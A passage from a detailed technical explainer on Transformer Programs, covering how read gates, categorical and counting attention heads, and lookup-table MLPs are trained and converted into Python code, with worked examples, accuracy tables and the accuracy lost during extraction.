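The small model has about 2 × 10²² possible programs. The read gates account for a factor of only 216 (2³ settings for the first head times 3³ for the second), and the matching rules account for the other 10²⁰. But the gates determine what the rules mean, so changing one gate can make all ten rows of a good rule useless. For example, a row that matches query value 3 to key value 2 can express "look at the previous position" if both gates select positions. If the query gate switches to tokens, the same row matches a certain token to position 2.

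The number of gate settings rises quickly in deeper models, because each component adds a variable that all later layers can read. In an attention-only model with *H* heads per layer, a head in layer *l* can read *m* = 2 + (*l* − 1)*H* variables, so there are *m*³ ways to set its three gates. The count for the best sorting model also includes lookup tables and numerical variables. A numerical head takes its query and key from the categorical variables and its value from the numerical ones, the first of which is a constant 1.

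| Layer | Categorical variables | Numbers | Gate settings per categorical head | Gate settings per numerical head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 5,832 | 2,916 |

With four heads of each kind per layer, there are about 5 × 10⁵⁷ ways to set the gates of all 24 heads, not counting matching rules or lookup tables. The number of gate scores grows much more slowly: a categorical head in the third layer has 54, compared with six in the first. But a third-layer gate initially blends 18 variables instead of two.

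### Splitting words into several variables

One-hot tokens are practical only for small vocabularies, and Friedman and colleagues use them for vocabularies of fewer than 100 tokens. Their language tasks use the 10,000 most common words, and a single variable with that many values would need a predicate matrix with 100 million entries for every head.

They instead represent each word by several categorical variables and learn which values to assign to it. In the best model for finding names in news text, each word has four variables with 32 values each, which gives 32⁴, or about a million, possible codes in only 128 coordinates. The read gates treat the four variables separately, so a first-layer head chooses among five variables, these four and position. One head can therefore compare only one part of a word's code with one part of another's, and can't test directly whether two words are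 the same.

Learning the codes adds 128 scores for each word, or 1.28 million in all, but the training set has only about 14,000 sentences. Friedman and colleagues therefore initialized the embeddings from GloVe, a published set of 300-dimensional word vectors that tend to be similar for words with similar uses. Their model scored 76.1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. An ordinary transformer that also started from GloVe scored 70.5, and a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label scored 66.2.

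A reader can interpret a variable by listing the words that share each value. In the name-finding program, one value of the fourth variable covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", and another covers "at", "In" and "Saturday". One head copies this variable from the previous word, and the classifier raises the score for a place name if that word is in the same group as "at". Other groups make less sense, such as the one containing "second", "told", "did" and "spokesman".

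Some words get identical codes. In a program that classifies questions by the type of answer expected, "when" and "date" have the same value for all four variables, so no later component can tell them apart. This may matter little here, since both words suggest a numerical answer, but a task that depended on the difference would be impossible with this embedding.

### Which variables trained heads read

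Friedman and colleagues also counted what the heads read in programs trained on the algorithmic tasks, each with three layers of four categorical and four numerical heads. Their slides give these shares for the categorical heads:

| Gate | Layer | Token | Position | Output of a head | Output of a lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 21% | 79% | – | – |
| Query | 2 | 4% | 54% | 12% | 29% |
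| Query | 3 | 4% | 58% | 17% | 21% |
| Key | 1 | 17% | 83% | – | – |
| Key | 2 | 4% | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| Key | 3 | 29% | 54% | 8% | 8% |
| Value | 1 | 83% | 17% | – | – |
| Value | 2 | 42% | 0% | 38% | 21% |
| Value | 3 | 25% | 0% | 58% | 17% |

First-layer heads most commonly find a position by its number and copy the token there. Later heads still mostly search by position, but more often copy something that an earlier component computed. The sample is small. The shares are consistent with 24 heads per layer, so 4% would be a single head.

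Comparing the shares with random choice helps show which preferences training produced. Friedman and colleagues tried two or four lookup tables per layer, which gives a second-layer head eight or ten categorical variables to choose from. A random key gate would pick position 10–13% of the time, far below the observed 83%. The share of second-layer value gates that read a head's output is 38%, slightly below the 40–50% expected by chance.

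Numerical heads use computed variables more than categorical heads do. In the third layer, 83% of their queries come from earlier heads or lookup tables, compared with 38% for categorical heads. Their value gates read earlier heads' outputs 83% of the time in the second layer and 79% in the third, but random choice would give 80% and 89%. These rates are therefore weak evidence that the models learned to build one count on another.

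The counts include every head, even those whose output has little effect on the answer, so they don't show how much each variable matters. The preference for positions partly reflects the tasks, since reversing or sorting a string depends on where each token should go. Training may strengthen this preference, because position is an exact one-hot vector from the first training step, while the outputs of earlier heads are blends that are still changing.

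## Categorical attention: learned matching rules and a single winning position

After the read gates select a categorical head's query, key and value variables, the head uses the query and key to find a position and copies the value stored there. Training determines which query values match which key values. Every head picks one position from the matches by the same procedure, which is fixed by the architecture.

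### How a head finds and copies a value

The matching rule is the predicate matrix, a *k*-by-*k* table with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. Every row contains a single 1, so each query value matches exactly one key value. The columns are unconstrained, so several query values can match the same key value, and often do, although Friedman and colleagues call the mapping one-to-one. During training, each row is a separate Gumbel-softmax choice among the *k* key values.

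The head uses this table to fill in a score matrix S, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position:

```
S = (x W_Q) W_predicate (x W_K)ᵀ
```

For each position, x W_Q gives the query variable as a one-hot vector. Multiplying this vector by the predicate matrix selects a row, and multiplying that row by a key's one-hot vector selects an entry. S_ij is therefore 1 if the key at position *j* has the value that matches the query at position *i*, and 0 otherwise.

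In the small in-context model, for example, the second head takes the token as its query and the first head's copy of the previous token as its key. At the last position of "a1b2b2a", the query is "a", which matches the key value "a":

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Key | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
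| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head puts all its attention on the position with the highest score and outputs the value there, which is the token "1":

```
A_i = One-hot( argmax_j S_ij )
```

This is called hard attention. Friedman and colleagues took the single-winner requirement from Tracr, the RASP compiler. Without it, the output would not always be a categorical variable. If two positions matched and held "b" and "d", an average would give half of each, which is not one of the *k* named values. A later head that used this output as its query would average the rows for "b" and "d". With eight values, averages of two values alone would add 28 possible outputs, and the extracted code would need a rule for each.

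### When no position matches, or several do

A row of the predicate matrix specifies a key value, which may occur at several positions or at none. Friedman and colleagues handle both cases by adjusting the scores before the argmax.

If nothing matches, the head attends to the first position, which holds a marker for the beginning of the sequence. Numbering positions from 1, the adjustment is

```
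S̄_i1 = S_i1 + (1 − max_j S_ij)
```

If no position matches, the maximum is 0 and the first position gets a score of 1; otherwise, the maximum is 1 and nothing changes.

If several positions match, the nearest one wins. Each score is multiplied by a factor that depends on distance:

```
S̄_ij = S_ij × b_(i−j)
```

In most of their experiments, the factor falls from 1 at distance 1 to 1/*N* at distance *N*. If it falls in equal steps, it is (*N* + 1 − *d*)/*N* at distance *d*. A position's factor for itself is also 1/*N*, which is lower than its factor for any other position in the sequence, so a head copies from its own position only when no other position matches. Two matches at equal distances to the left and right still tie, unless a causal mask hides the later positions.

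The default has to use the scores from before the distance adjustment. Suppose *N* is 8 and the only match is six positions away, where the factor is 3/8. If the default used the adjusted score, it would add 5/8 to the first position, and the head would select that position instead of the valid match.

Tracr has a simpler default. In an online discussion, vlad m, one of its developers, explained that Tracr fixes the first token's attention score at 0.5. Non-matches score 0 and matches score 1, so attention goes to the first token only if nothing else matches.

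In the extracted Python, the library function `select_closest` applies both rules, so a reader needs to learn them only once. Each head's own code consists of its predicate and the names of its three variables.

### The in-context program, step by step

The two predicates that Friedman and colleagues extracted for the in-context task contain these rules:

| Head | Query value | Key value it matches |
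|---|---|---|
| First | Positions 2 to 7 | The position before |
| First | Positions 1 and 9 | Position 0 |
| First | Positions 0 and 8 | Position 7 |
| Second | A letter | The same letter |
| Second | A number, the start marker or padding | Padding |

In the extracted Python, each predicate is a function that goes through its cases with `if` statements. Both heads copy tokens, and a causal mask limits them to the current and earlier positions. For "a1b2b2a", they produce the following:

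| Position | Token | First head attends to | First head writes | Second head attends to | Second head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 (default) | start | 0 (default) | start |
| 1 | a | 0 | start | 0 (default) | start |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | a | 0 (default) | start |
| 3 | b | 2 | 1 | 0 (default) | start |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | b | 0 (default) | start |
| 5 | b | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | b | 0 (default) | start |
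| 7 | a | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first head labels each number with the letter before it. The second head finds the number labeled with the current letter. Elhage and colleagues had already found this arrangement, known as an induction head, in ordinary transformers.

The solution relies on the default rule. When "b" first appears, at position 3, no earlier number has "b" as its label, so the second head returns the start marker. The classifier only has to translate the start marker into "unknown" and pass numbers through. The nearest-match rule makes no difference to the answers here. If the input ended in "b", positions 4 and 6 would both match, but both would hold "2" because each letter keeps the same number throughout a sequence.

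Some rows of the first predicate look like mistakes. Position 9 matches position 0 instead of position 8, and position 0 matches position 7, which the mask hides. Neither affects the second head's answers. Letters occupy the odd positions in this task, and the token that the first head copies to a letter's position matters only if it is also a letter, which could cause a false match. Position 9 can therefore copy the start marker from position 0 as safely as the number from position 8. Position 0 uses the default whatever its row contains.

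The formula for S explains why training leaves such rows alone. The entry for query value *a* and key value *b* affects the scores only for pairs of positions with those values, so its gradient comes only from those pairs. If a row never changes the answer, its gradient has no consistent direction. The conversion prints the row like any other, so the reader has to work out that it doesn't matter.

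Heads that copy from a fixed offset also appear in other trained programs. Zhang and colleagues extracted a program that adds the last two inputs, in which particular heads retrieve the previous token. In *Reproduction Blog*, a student reproduction of the original work, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues trained a one-layer program that shifts a string one place to the left, so that "abcd" becomes "bcda", with 100% accuracy. In one head, each position matches the next, and position 7 wraps around to position 1. On its own, this wraparound is right only for strings that end at position 7, because the match for a given position can't depend on the length of the input.

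### Testing whether a value is present

Matching and the default rule together also let a head test for the presence of a value. In a sorting program with two layers, Friedman and colleagues found a head that uses the position as its query and the token as both its key and its value:

| Query position | Matching token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 |

Positions 1 and 2 receive a "1" if the sequence contains one anywhere, and the start marker if it doesn't. The classifier then raises the score for "1" at those positions, since small tokens belong near the beginning of a sorted string. Similarly, it raises the score for "4" at positions 3 to 6 when they receive a "4". This is a rule of thumb, because a string of mostly large tokens could have its "4" at position 1, and the program needs other heads to correct such cases.

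A program that checks two types of brackets uses the same kind of test more cleanly. A lookup table in its first layer writes the value 13 wherever a bracket closes the wrong type, as in "(}". In the second layer, 15 of the 16 query positions match the value 13, so the head copies this error signal to later positions, where the string is still invalid.

Such heads produce short code because the conversion groups query values that match the same key value into one branch. The bracket program's warning head has two branches, one for the fifteen positions and one for the exception. The program's previous-token head has almost as many branches as there are positions, although its rule is easier to describe in words.

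### Relaxed attention during training

The argmax over positions blocks gradients, so training replaces it with a softmax at the same falling temperature as the other choices. In the first example, the last position had eight keys and one match. With a score of 1 for the match, 0 for the rest, no noise and no distance factor, the match has the weight

```
e^(1/τ) / ( e^(1/τ) + 7 )
```

The epochs below follow the schedule for the algorithmic tasks:

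| τ | Epoch (of 250) | Weight of the match | Weight of each other key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 48 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 149 | above 0.999 | 0.00005 |

At the start of training, even a head with a perfect rule therefore outputs roughly the average of all values in the sequence. The matching position gets most of the attention weight only after about 77 epochs. Until then, later components can learn to use the average, which reflects how common each token is, instead of the copied value.

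Friedman and colleagues define attention during training as Gumbel-Softmax(S_i) and give no factor that scales the scores. As the temperature approaches zero, the Gumbel noise turns attention into a random draw of one position, with probabilities given by the softmax of the scores. If one of eight keys matches and scores 1 while the others score 0, the match wins with probability e/(e + 7), or about 28%. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is larger than the gap between a match and a non-match. At low temperatures, the head would copy a single value, but from the wrong position about 72% of the time. With sixteen keys, the match would win only about 15% of draws.

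The read gates and predicate rows don't have this problem because training can push their scores as far apart as necessary, whereas the entries of S can't go above 1. For soft attention to settle on the position that the hard model will pick, the implementation has to differ from the formula. It could leave out the noise at this step, which gives the weights in the table, or multiply the scores by a constant. A factor of about 6.5 would let a lone match among eight keys win 99% of draws. The in-context program's perfect test accuracy is compatible with any of these versions, because the hard model uses a plain argmax without noise.

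The distance factor makes soft attention less concentrated on the match, even without noise. In the example, the match is five positions away. With *N* = 10 and equal steps, its score drops from 1 to 0.6, and its weight at τ = 0.1 drops from above 0.999 to 0.983.

When several positions match, the nearest is harder to separate from the rest. If *N* is 8 and the matching positions lie at distances 1 and 2, their scores are 1 and 0.875. At τ = 0.1, the nearer position gets a weight of 0.78. Its weight doesn't reach 0.99 until τ is about 0.027, around epoch 206. With *N* = 16, it reaches 0.99 around epoch 237. A task that depends on the nearest of several matches therefore gets a clear signal only late in training, at temperatures where most draws give the discrete choices almost no gradient.

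The default rule also behaves differently when the predicate is soft. Suppose the matching entry in a row has the highest score, *m* instead of 1, and the first position's own score is close to 0. The default then adds 1 − *m* to the first position, which outranks the match until *m* exceeds 0.5. In a row with ten equal entries, every position scores 0.1 and the default raises the first to 1. Early in training, heads therefore favor the start marker, though only weakly at τ = 3.

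### Rules that match several values

Some common rules are awkward to express with only one key value per row. The standard example is "less than", where a query value *n* matches every key value below *n*. Weiss and colleagues use this rule for sorting in RASP, where the number of smaller tokens in the string gives each token's place in the sorted output, apart from ties.

Each head in a Transformer Program matches a query value to a single key value, so it can match the query value 7 to only one of the smaller values 0 to 6. Numerical heads count all matching positions, but they follow the same rule. Counting all tokens smaller than the query therefore takes seven numerical heads for eight possible values and fifteen for sixteen. The final classifier can add up their counts, but lookup tables must combine the counts into one variable before a later head can use the total as its query. Lee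 and colleagues wrote reference programs by hand and found that composing the restricted operations can take many layers or large lookup tables, though they don't claim that their programs are the smallest possible.

Transformers can learn to sort short strings without counting. Friedman and colleagues trained models that used only categorical variables, so they couldn't count, but still got 99.99% of tokens right with eight token values and strings of up to eight tokens. On strings of up to sixteen tokens, Sochirca and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 99.12% with eight token values to 88.09% with sixteen. This drop would be expected if the programs rely on separate tests for individual values, but a larger vocabulary also makes the search for a program harder, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

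Friedman and colleagues also tried predicate matrices that allow several 1s per row. Instead of one Gumbel-softmax choice per row, each entry becomes its own on-off choice through a Gumbel-sigmoid, the two-option version of the same relaxation:

```
W_ab = sigmoid( (ψ_ab + g − g′) / τ )
```

ψ_ab is the entry's trainable score, and *g* and *g*′ are two Gumbel draws. The matrix still has *k*² scores, so the change adds no parameters. In preliminary experiments, these models performed about as well as the originals but were harder to understand. Friedman and colleagues give no figures, so the evidence is weak. Still, if accuracy hardly changes when one head can express "less than", the narrow matching rules were probably not the main limit on these tasks. That fits their broader finding that training often fails to find attention rules the architecture can express.

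Rows become harder to read because nothing in training favours regular sets of values. A reader would recognize 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the "less than" row for the value 5, but would have to work out why a row grouped 0, 3, 4 and 7 together.

Score-based attention is a different extension, which Weiss and colleagues described for RASP as `select_best`. Besides the predicate, each head has a function that gives every query-key pair a real-valued score, and the head attends to the matching key with the highest score. Friedman and colleagues mention a construction by Yao and colleagues (2021) for checking brackets, in which the score is the key's position, so the head finds the most recent opening bracket at the same nesting depth.

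The built-in nearest-match rule can already handle that example if a causal mask hides later positions and one variable records both the bracket's type and its depth. The most recent match is then also the nearest. But the built-in rule can't rank keys by their content. A score that falls as the token value rises would let one head find the smallest token in a string, whereas an ordinary categorical head can only test for one value chosen in advance.

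Each extension gives a row more to specify. For a variable with eight values, the number of options per row grows quickly:

| Type of rule | What a row specifies | Options per row |
|---|---|---|
| Original predicate | One key value | 8 |
| Several matches allowed | Any set of key values | 256 |
| Score-based, without ties | A ranking of all key values | 40,320 |

A ranking also makes a single step of the program harder to interpret. When an ordinary head attends to position 2, a reader knows that position 2 holds the one matching value and that no closer position does. With score-based attention, it also means that no other matching key ranked higher, so the reader has to check the ranking against every token. Friedman and colleagues left out score-based heads for this reason. Lai-Dang and colleagues later combined them with categorical attention in a mechanism that accounts for uncertainty.

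## Lookup-table MLPs and attention that counts

A categorical head copies a value from one position to another. It can't combine two values at the same position or count how many positions match its rule. For these jobs, Transformer Programs use lookup-table MLPs, which turn two variables into a new one, and numerical attention heads, which count matches.

### From a small network to a table

Each MLP has two read gates, which work like those of a head and select two variables at the same position. The two one-hot vectors go into an ordinary network *f* with one hidden layer, which returns a score for each of *k* possible outputs. The MLP writes only the top-scoring output to the stream:

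```
z = One-hot( argmax f(x W_in) )
```

Friedman and colleagues can let the weights of *f* be any real numbers because *f* receives only *k*² different inputs once the model is discrete. For *k* = 8, the conversion runs *f* on all 64 pairs, records the top output for each, and discards the network. The resulting table describes *f* exactly, however complicated its weights are. An unrestricted MLP would read every variable at once, so with 18 categorical variables of eight values each, as at the start of the best sorting model's third layer, its table would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ entries.

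*f* can represent any table of two inputs if it has one hidden unit per pair of values. Each unit adds the two coordinates that match its pair, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, so it is active only for that pair. With fewer units, the entries share weights, and a gradient step that corrects one entry also changes others. Pairs that never occur in training still get entries, and the code doesn't show which entries these are.

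### A table for mismatched brackets

In the task called Dyck-2, the input is a string of round and curly brackets, and the model must label each prefix as valid, as the beginning of a valid string, or as invalid. The bracket program with the warning head, described above, gets its error signal from an MLP that reads the current bracket and the previous one, which another head has copied. The MLP returns these values:

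| Previous bracket | Current ( | Current ) | Current { | Current } |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 7 | 0 | 7 | **13** |
| ) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| { | 7 | **13** | 7 | 0 |
| } | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The numbers are arbitrary labels. The value 13, the error signal, marks the two mismatches, "(}" and "{)". The value 7 marks two opening brackets in a row, and 4 mostly marks two closing ones. The exception is "{" after ")", which also gets 4, although the other three cases of an opening bracket after a closing one get 0.

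Each variable in this program can take 16 values, so the full table has 256 entries. The conversion shortens such tables by making the most common output the default, here 7. That default also applies when the previous token is the start marker, so another component has to detect strings that begin with a closing bracket.

The table compares only neighbouring characters. The strings "{()}" and "(()}" both end in ")}", so both get a 4 at the end, although only the first is valid.

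### Training the table and limiting its size

Friedman and colleagues explain how they relax the argmax in attention, but not the one in the MLP. *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*, a student project by Menon and Beloglazov that extends the method, describes the MLP's output as a Gumbel-softmax sample. Sampling this way adds Gumbel noise to the *k* scores from *f* and divides the results by a temperature, with a separate draw of noise at every position. Like the scores of a read gate, these scores have no upper limit, so training can push them far enough apart that the noise rarely changes which one is largest.

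The inputs are also soft, so *f* can receive a blend of values. Because *f* is nonlinear, its output for a blend can differ from any mixture of its outputs for the pure values. The table lists outputs only for pure values, so it omits whatever *f* learns about blends.

The table has *k*^ℓ entries for ℓ inputs:

| Cardinality *k* | Two inputs | Three inputs | Four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most algorithmic tasks) | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |
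| 16 (bracket tasks) | 256 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| 32 (finding names) | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| 64 (classifying texts) | 4,096 | 262,144 | 16,777,216 |

Friedman and colleagues use two inputs per lookup table in all their experiments. Two tables in sequence can handle three variables, but only if the first table's *k* possible output values are enough to encode the relevant information about the first two variables.

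Some tasks, such as frequency ranking, are harder to break into parts. The model must list the distinct values from most to least frequent, with ties going to the value that appears first. A matching rule can test whether two positions are equal, but it can't directly test whether one comes before the other. Lee and colleagues' handwritten program therefore makes the comparison in a table that takes the count and first position of every value as input. The table's size grows roughly as *N*^*V*, where *N* is the sequence length and *V* is the number of token values. That is about 262,000 for *N* = 8 and *V* = 6, and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ if both double.

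### Counting with a constant

A numerical head finds matches with the same kind of predicate matrix as a categorical head, but it adds up numbers instead of copying a value. At the input, every position holds one number, a constant 1. If *v*_j is the number at position *j*, the output at position *i* is

```
out_i = Σ_j S_ij v_j
```

There is no argmax, no preference for the nearest match and no default position. A query without any match gets 0.

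The histogram task asks how often each token occurs in the string. For "abbc", the head reads the token as both query and key, and its predicate matches each letter to itself:

| Query token | Key a | Key b | Key b | Key c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final classifier can turn this number into a label without a lookup table. If it gives label *c* the score *cn* − *c*²/2 for a count of *n*, label *n* always scores highest. For *n* = 2, the labels 1, 2 and 3 score 1.5, 2 and 1.5.

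Lookup tables can also take counts as input. In the double histogram task, the answer for each token is the number of distinct tokens that occur as often as it does. One program that Friedman and colleagues extracted has a head with the rule above and an MLP that reads the head's count through both gates. The MLP returns 4 for a count of 0 or 1, and 0 for anything higher. In the classifier, the 0 raises the scores for the answers 1 and 2 and lowers those for larger answers. This is a sensible guess because if a token occurs many times in a string of at most eight tokens, few others can occur equally often.

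During training, the rows of the predicate are soft, so the counts are fractional. If the row for "b" puts 0.6 on "b" and 0.2 each on "a" and "c", the head counts 1.6 instead of 2 in "abbc". But every match contributes to the sum and receives a gradient, and the head doesn't have to pick a single position using scores that can't exceed 1. Judging by the formulas, a numerical head should be easier to train than a categorical one.

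### Keeping the numbers in range

A lookup table for numbers is possible only if the numbers come from a finite list. A head that adds 1s over *N* positions returns an integer from 0 to *N*. A second-layer head that adds such counts can reach *N*², and a third-layer head can reach *N*³. Lee and colleagues traced a histogram program in which, for seven copies of the token 4, the first head counts seven at each position and a later head adds the seven sevens to get 49.

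An MLP whose two inputs both have the largest possible range needs this many entries:

| Layer of the heads it reads | Largest value | Entries for *N* = 8 | Entries for *N* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *N* | 81 | 289 |
| 2 | *N*² | 4,225 | 66,049 |
| 3 | *N*³ | 263,169 | 16,785,409 |

Many of these entries are unreachable. When a head adds up a token's own counts, for instance, the result is always a square.

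RASP lets numerical variables take any value. Friedman and colleagues considered learnable numbers at the input but warned that this might make it impossible to list all of an MLP's cases. For example, if each of eight tokens had its own learned number, the sum over eight positions could take up to 6,435 values.

### Why ordinary attention needs help to count

Standard attention averages the values it selects. The average of any number of 1s is 1, so an ordinary head with the histogram rule would return 1 for every token. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves more generally that attention in a transformer without position information or a causal mask preserves only the proportions of the tokens, so "10" and "1100" get the same representation.

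A start marker gets around the problem, much as in RASP's computation of `length`. If a head spreads its attention equally over *n* matches and the marker, and only the marker holds a 1, the average is 1/(*n* + 1), from which an MLP can recover *n*. Larger counts are harder to tell apart because their averages are closer together, with seven matches giving 0.125 and eight giving 0.111. Lindner and colleagues' compiler also needs both an attention layer and an MLP for RASP's counting operation.

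In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained ordinary one-layer transformers on the histogram task, with ten tokens drawn from 32 values. They distinguish two ways to count. In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens with each other, and a single hidden neuron is enough to read off the result. In inventory-based counting, the feed-forward layer has at least one neuron for each token value and in effect memorizes the alphabet. Models with softmax attention and a start marker were nearly perfect with few neurons, provided the embeddings had more dimensions than there were token values. Without the marker, they also needed more than 32 neurons, so a small change in design determined which algorithm the models learned.

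### What built-in counting does to the results

A numerical head's formula already performs relation-based counting, so training only has to find what to count. For the histogram task with eight token values, a single numerical head has four gate settings and 8⁸ matching rules, or about 67 million programs, compared with 2 × 10²² for the small in-context model. Each correct row of the matching rule also helps on its own. Once "a" matches itself, the count for "a" is right, whatever the other rows contain.

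The results fit this account. *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a student reproduction by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, reports 100% on histogram with the smallest model tested, with one layer, two heads and two MLPs. Friedman and colleagues found that ordinary transformers beat Transformer Programs on most tasks except the histogram ones, and they suggest built-in counting as a possible reason for the exception. The perfect score on histogram is therefore weak evidence that gradient descent can find algorithms in this architecture.

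To measure how much the programs depend on it, Friedman and colleagues repeated their search with categorical heads and lookup tables only. These are the best token accuracies, in percent:

| Task | With numerical variables | Categorical only |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.0 | 83.2 |
| Double histogram | 98.4 | 55.9 |
| Most frequent (frequency ranking) | 75.7 | 64.1 |
| Reverse | 99.8 | 99.8 |
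| Sort | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Dyck-1 (one bracket type) | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.1 | 99.2 |

The three tasks that ask about frequencies get much worse, and the other four hardly change.

The model may do little counting even to reach 83.2% on histogram. A categorical head can look for the same token and copy its position. The nearest-match rule puts the current position last, so the head copies that position only if the token occurs once. A lookup table that compares the copied position with the current one can separate tokens that occur once from repeated ones. A classifier that answered 1 for the former and 2 for the latter would be right for about 80% of tokens in random strings of six tokens with six possible values, and for 74% in strings of seven. Lee and colleagues list six values and up to seven tokens as the standard range for this task.

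The bracket results are more surprising, since the natural method is to count unmatched brackets. But the data may make that count less important. About half of the strings are random, and roughly 80% of random strings of fifteen round brackets become invalid at some point. From then on, every label is "invalid", so the program only has to pass on an error signal.

More built-in counting can help, though the evidence is limited. Menon and Beloglazov added a running count of every token value to the input. On double histogram with 16 token values and strings of up to 16 tokens, accuracy on whole sequences rose from 50.9% to 98.1%. They used only one seed, and their description of the task doesn't match the original one. When they also added a module that chooses among several ready-made statistics, accuracy on the original small version of the task fell from 99.9% to 82.2%.

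By contrast, Zhang and colleagues used attention only to fetch a number from another position. Their model did all its arithmetic in MLPs, which they later turned into formulas by symbolic regression. Lai-Dang and colleagues kept the counting heads and made them position-aware.

### Computation in the classifier

The final classifier also does arithmetic, adding up the variables' contributions to each possible answer. A categorical variable contributes a weight that depends on its current value, and a numerical variable contributes its value multiplied by a weight. The best sorting model ends with 221 coordinates and has eight possible answers, so its classifier has 1,768 weights.

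The classifier reads every variable, so no table can replace it. In that sorting model, the 26 categorical variables alone have about 3 × 10²³ combinations of values. The classifier can also do some counting. If several heads each test for a different token and the classifier gives their outputs equal weights, the score rises with the number of successful tests. The categorical-only experiment removed the counting heads, but the classifier could still count this way.

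In the frequency-ranking error described at the start, the count of four was correct, but each occurrence lowered the score of the right answer, 3, by 2.146 and the score of the wrong answer, 4, by only 0.361. The answer 1 also scored higher than 3, by 10.887 to 7.310, so the right answer ranked third.

Lee and colleagues then trained a larger model on more data, with more ties between frequent values, and traced the same input, 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4. The correct answer is still 4, 3, 1, but the new program returns 4, 1, 1. At the second output position, one of its heads correctly counts two 3s:

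| Contribution | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 1 (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| Count of 3s, which is 2 | −8.129 | +2.142 |
| Total | 9.036 | 13.771 |

Without the count's contribution, 3 would score more than five points higher than 1. The answer 4, also wrong, scored within 0.005 of the top answer. Again, the code that does the counting is correct.

A contribution towards the wrong answer isn't always an error, though. The histogram program that computes 49 comes from a model that Lee and colleagues retrained after an earlier one had no label for seven. The program answers every input in its range correctly. For seven copies of 4, its first count is 7, yet this count moves the scores 15.8 points towards the answer 6. The sum of 49 moves them 89.8 points towards 7, and the remaining features move them 60.6 points towards 6, which leaves 7 ahead by 13.4.

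These sums also cover only a count's direct effect on the answer. Later heads and tables may read the same count and contribute to the score, so subtracting the count's direct contribution isn't the same as removing the head. Each of the two ranking programs has 96 heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of code. Lee and colleagues explain individual errors but don't recover the full algorithm.

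## Turning the soft model into code, and the accuracy lost on the way

When training ends, every read gate and matching rule is still a list of scores, and the network computes with softmax weights. Extraction turns the scores into definite choices and prints them as Python. The resulting program can be much less accurate than the soft model.

### From scores to Python

Friedman and colleagues extract the most probable program under the trained scores Φ:

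```
θ* = argmax_θ p(θ | Φ)
```

Finding θ* takes no search. The distribution treats all choices as independent, so the most probable program simply combines the top-scoring option of each choice. The conversion has five steps:

1. For each read gate and each row of a predicate matrix, keep the top-scoring option, without adding noise.
2. Replace the softmax over positions, and the one over each MLP's outputs, with an argmax.
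3. Write each predicate as a function with `if` branches for the query values, and run each MLP on every possible input to fill in its lookup table.
4. Connect these functions with library calls: `select_closest` and `aggregate` for categorical heads, `select` and `aggregate_sum` for numerical ones.
5. Shorten the code and replace integers with the tokens they stand for.

After the second step, the model is discrete but still a neural network. The remaining steps rewrite it as a program without changing its answers. The program looks up the classifier's weights in a separate file.

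Besides merging branches and giving each table a default output, as described earlier, the conversion drops an MLP's second argument if both gates read the same variable. It also removes unreachable branches, which handle values that a variable never takes. Friedman and colleagues give the number of lines in their best programs, including library functions:

| Task | Before shortening | After shortening | Reduction |
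|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1,893 | 713 | 62% |
| Histogram | 324 | 160 | 51% |
| Double histogram | 1,309 | 423 | 68% |
| Sort | 1,503 | 635 | 58% |
| Most frequent | 1,880 | 666 | 65% |
| Dyck-1 | 9,975 | 892 | 91% |
| Dyck-2 | 5,406 | 733 | 86% |

The bracket programs shrink the most, probably because their variables have room for 16 values but often hold only a few kinds of bracket.

### Soft model, hard model and program

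Friedman and colleagues describe the Python program as functionally identical to the transformer. This is true of the hard model, but the soft model can give different answers from the program. Lee and colleagues therefore evaluate the soft model, the hard model and the program separately.

The hard model and the program should always agree, but software errors or rounded classifier weights could make their outputs differ. In one of the ranking programs described earlier, the scores of the top two answers were within 0.005 of each other, so a small change in the weights could reverse their order.

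Lee and colleagues guard against such differences when they search for errors. The Z3 solver searches a logical description of the hard model for inputs that should produce a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues count an input as a failure only if the Python program also gets it wrong. If the solver finds no failures, they still have to show that the description matches the program.

A published score may describe the soft model rather than the final program. Lee and colleagues report 57.60% sequence accuracy for frequency ranking after changing the training data. This is the soft model's accuracy, but the code they analyze comes from the final program.

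### Why the most probable program can be a bad one

Suppose again that a task needs two gates to read the same variable, either A or B. The first gate gives A a probability of 0.55, and the second gives B a probability of 0.55:

| First gate | Second gate | Probability | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.2475 | Yes |
| A | B | 0.3025 | No |
| B | A | 0.2025 | No |
| B | B | 0.2475 | Yes |

Extraction picks A for the first gate and B for the second. This is the most probable program, but it doesn't work.

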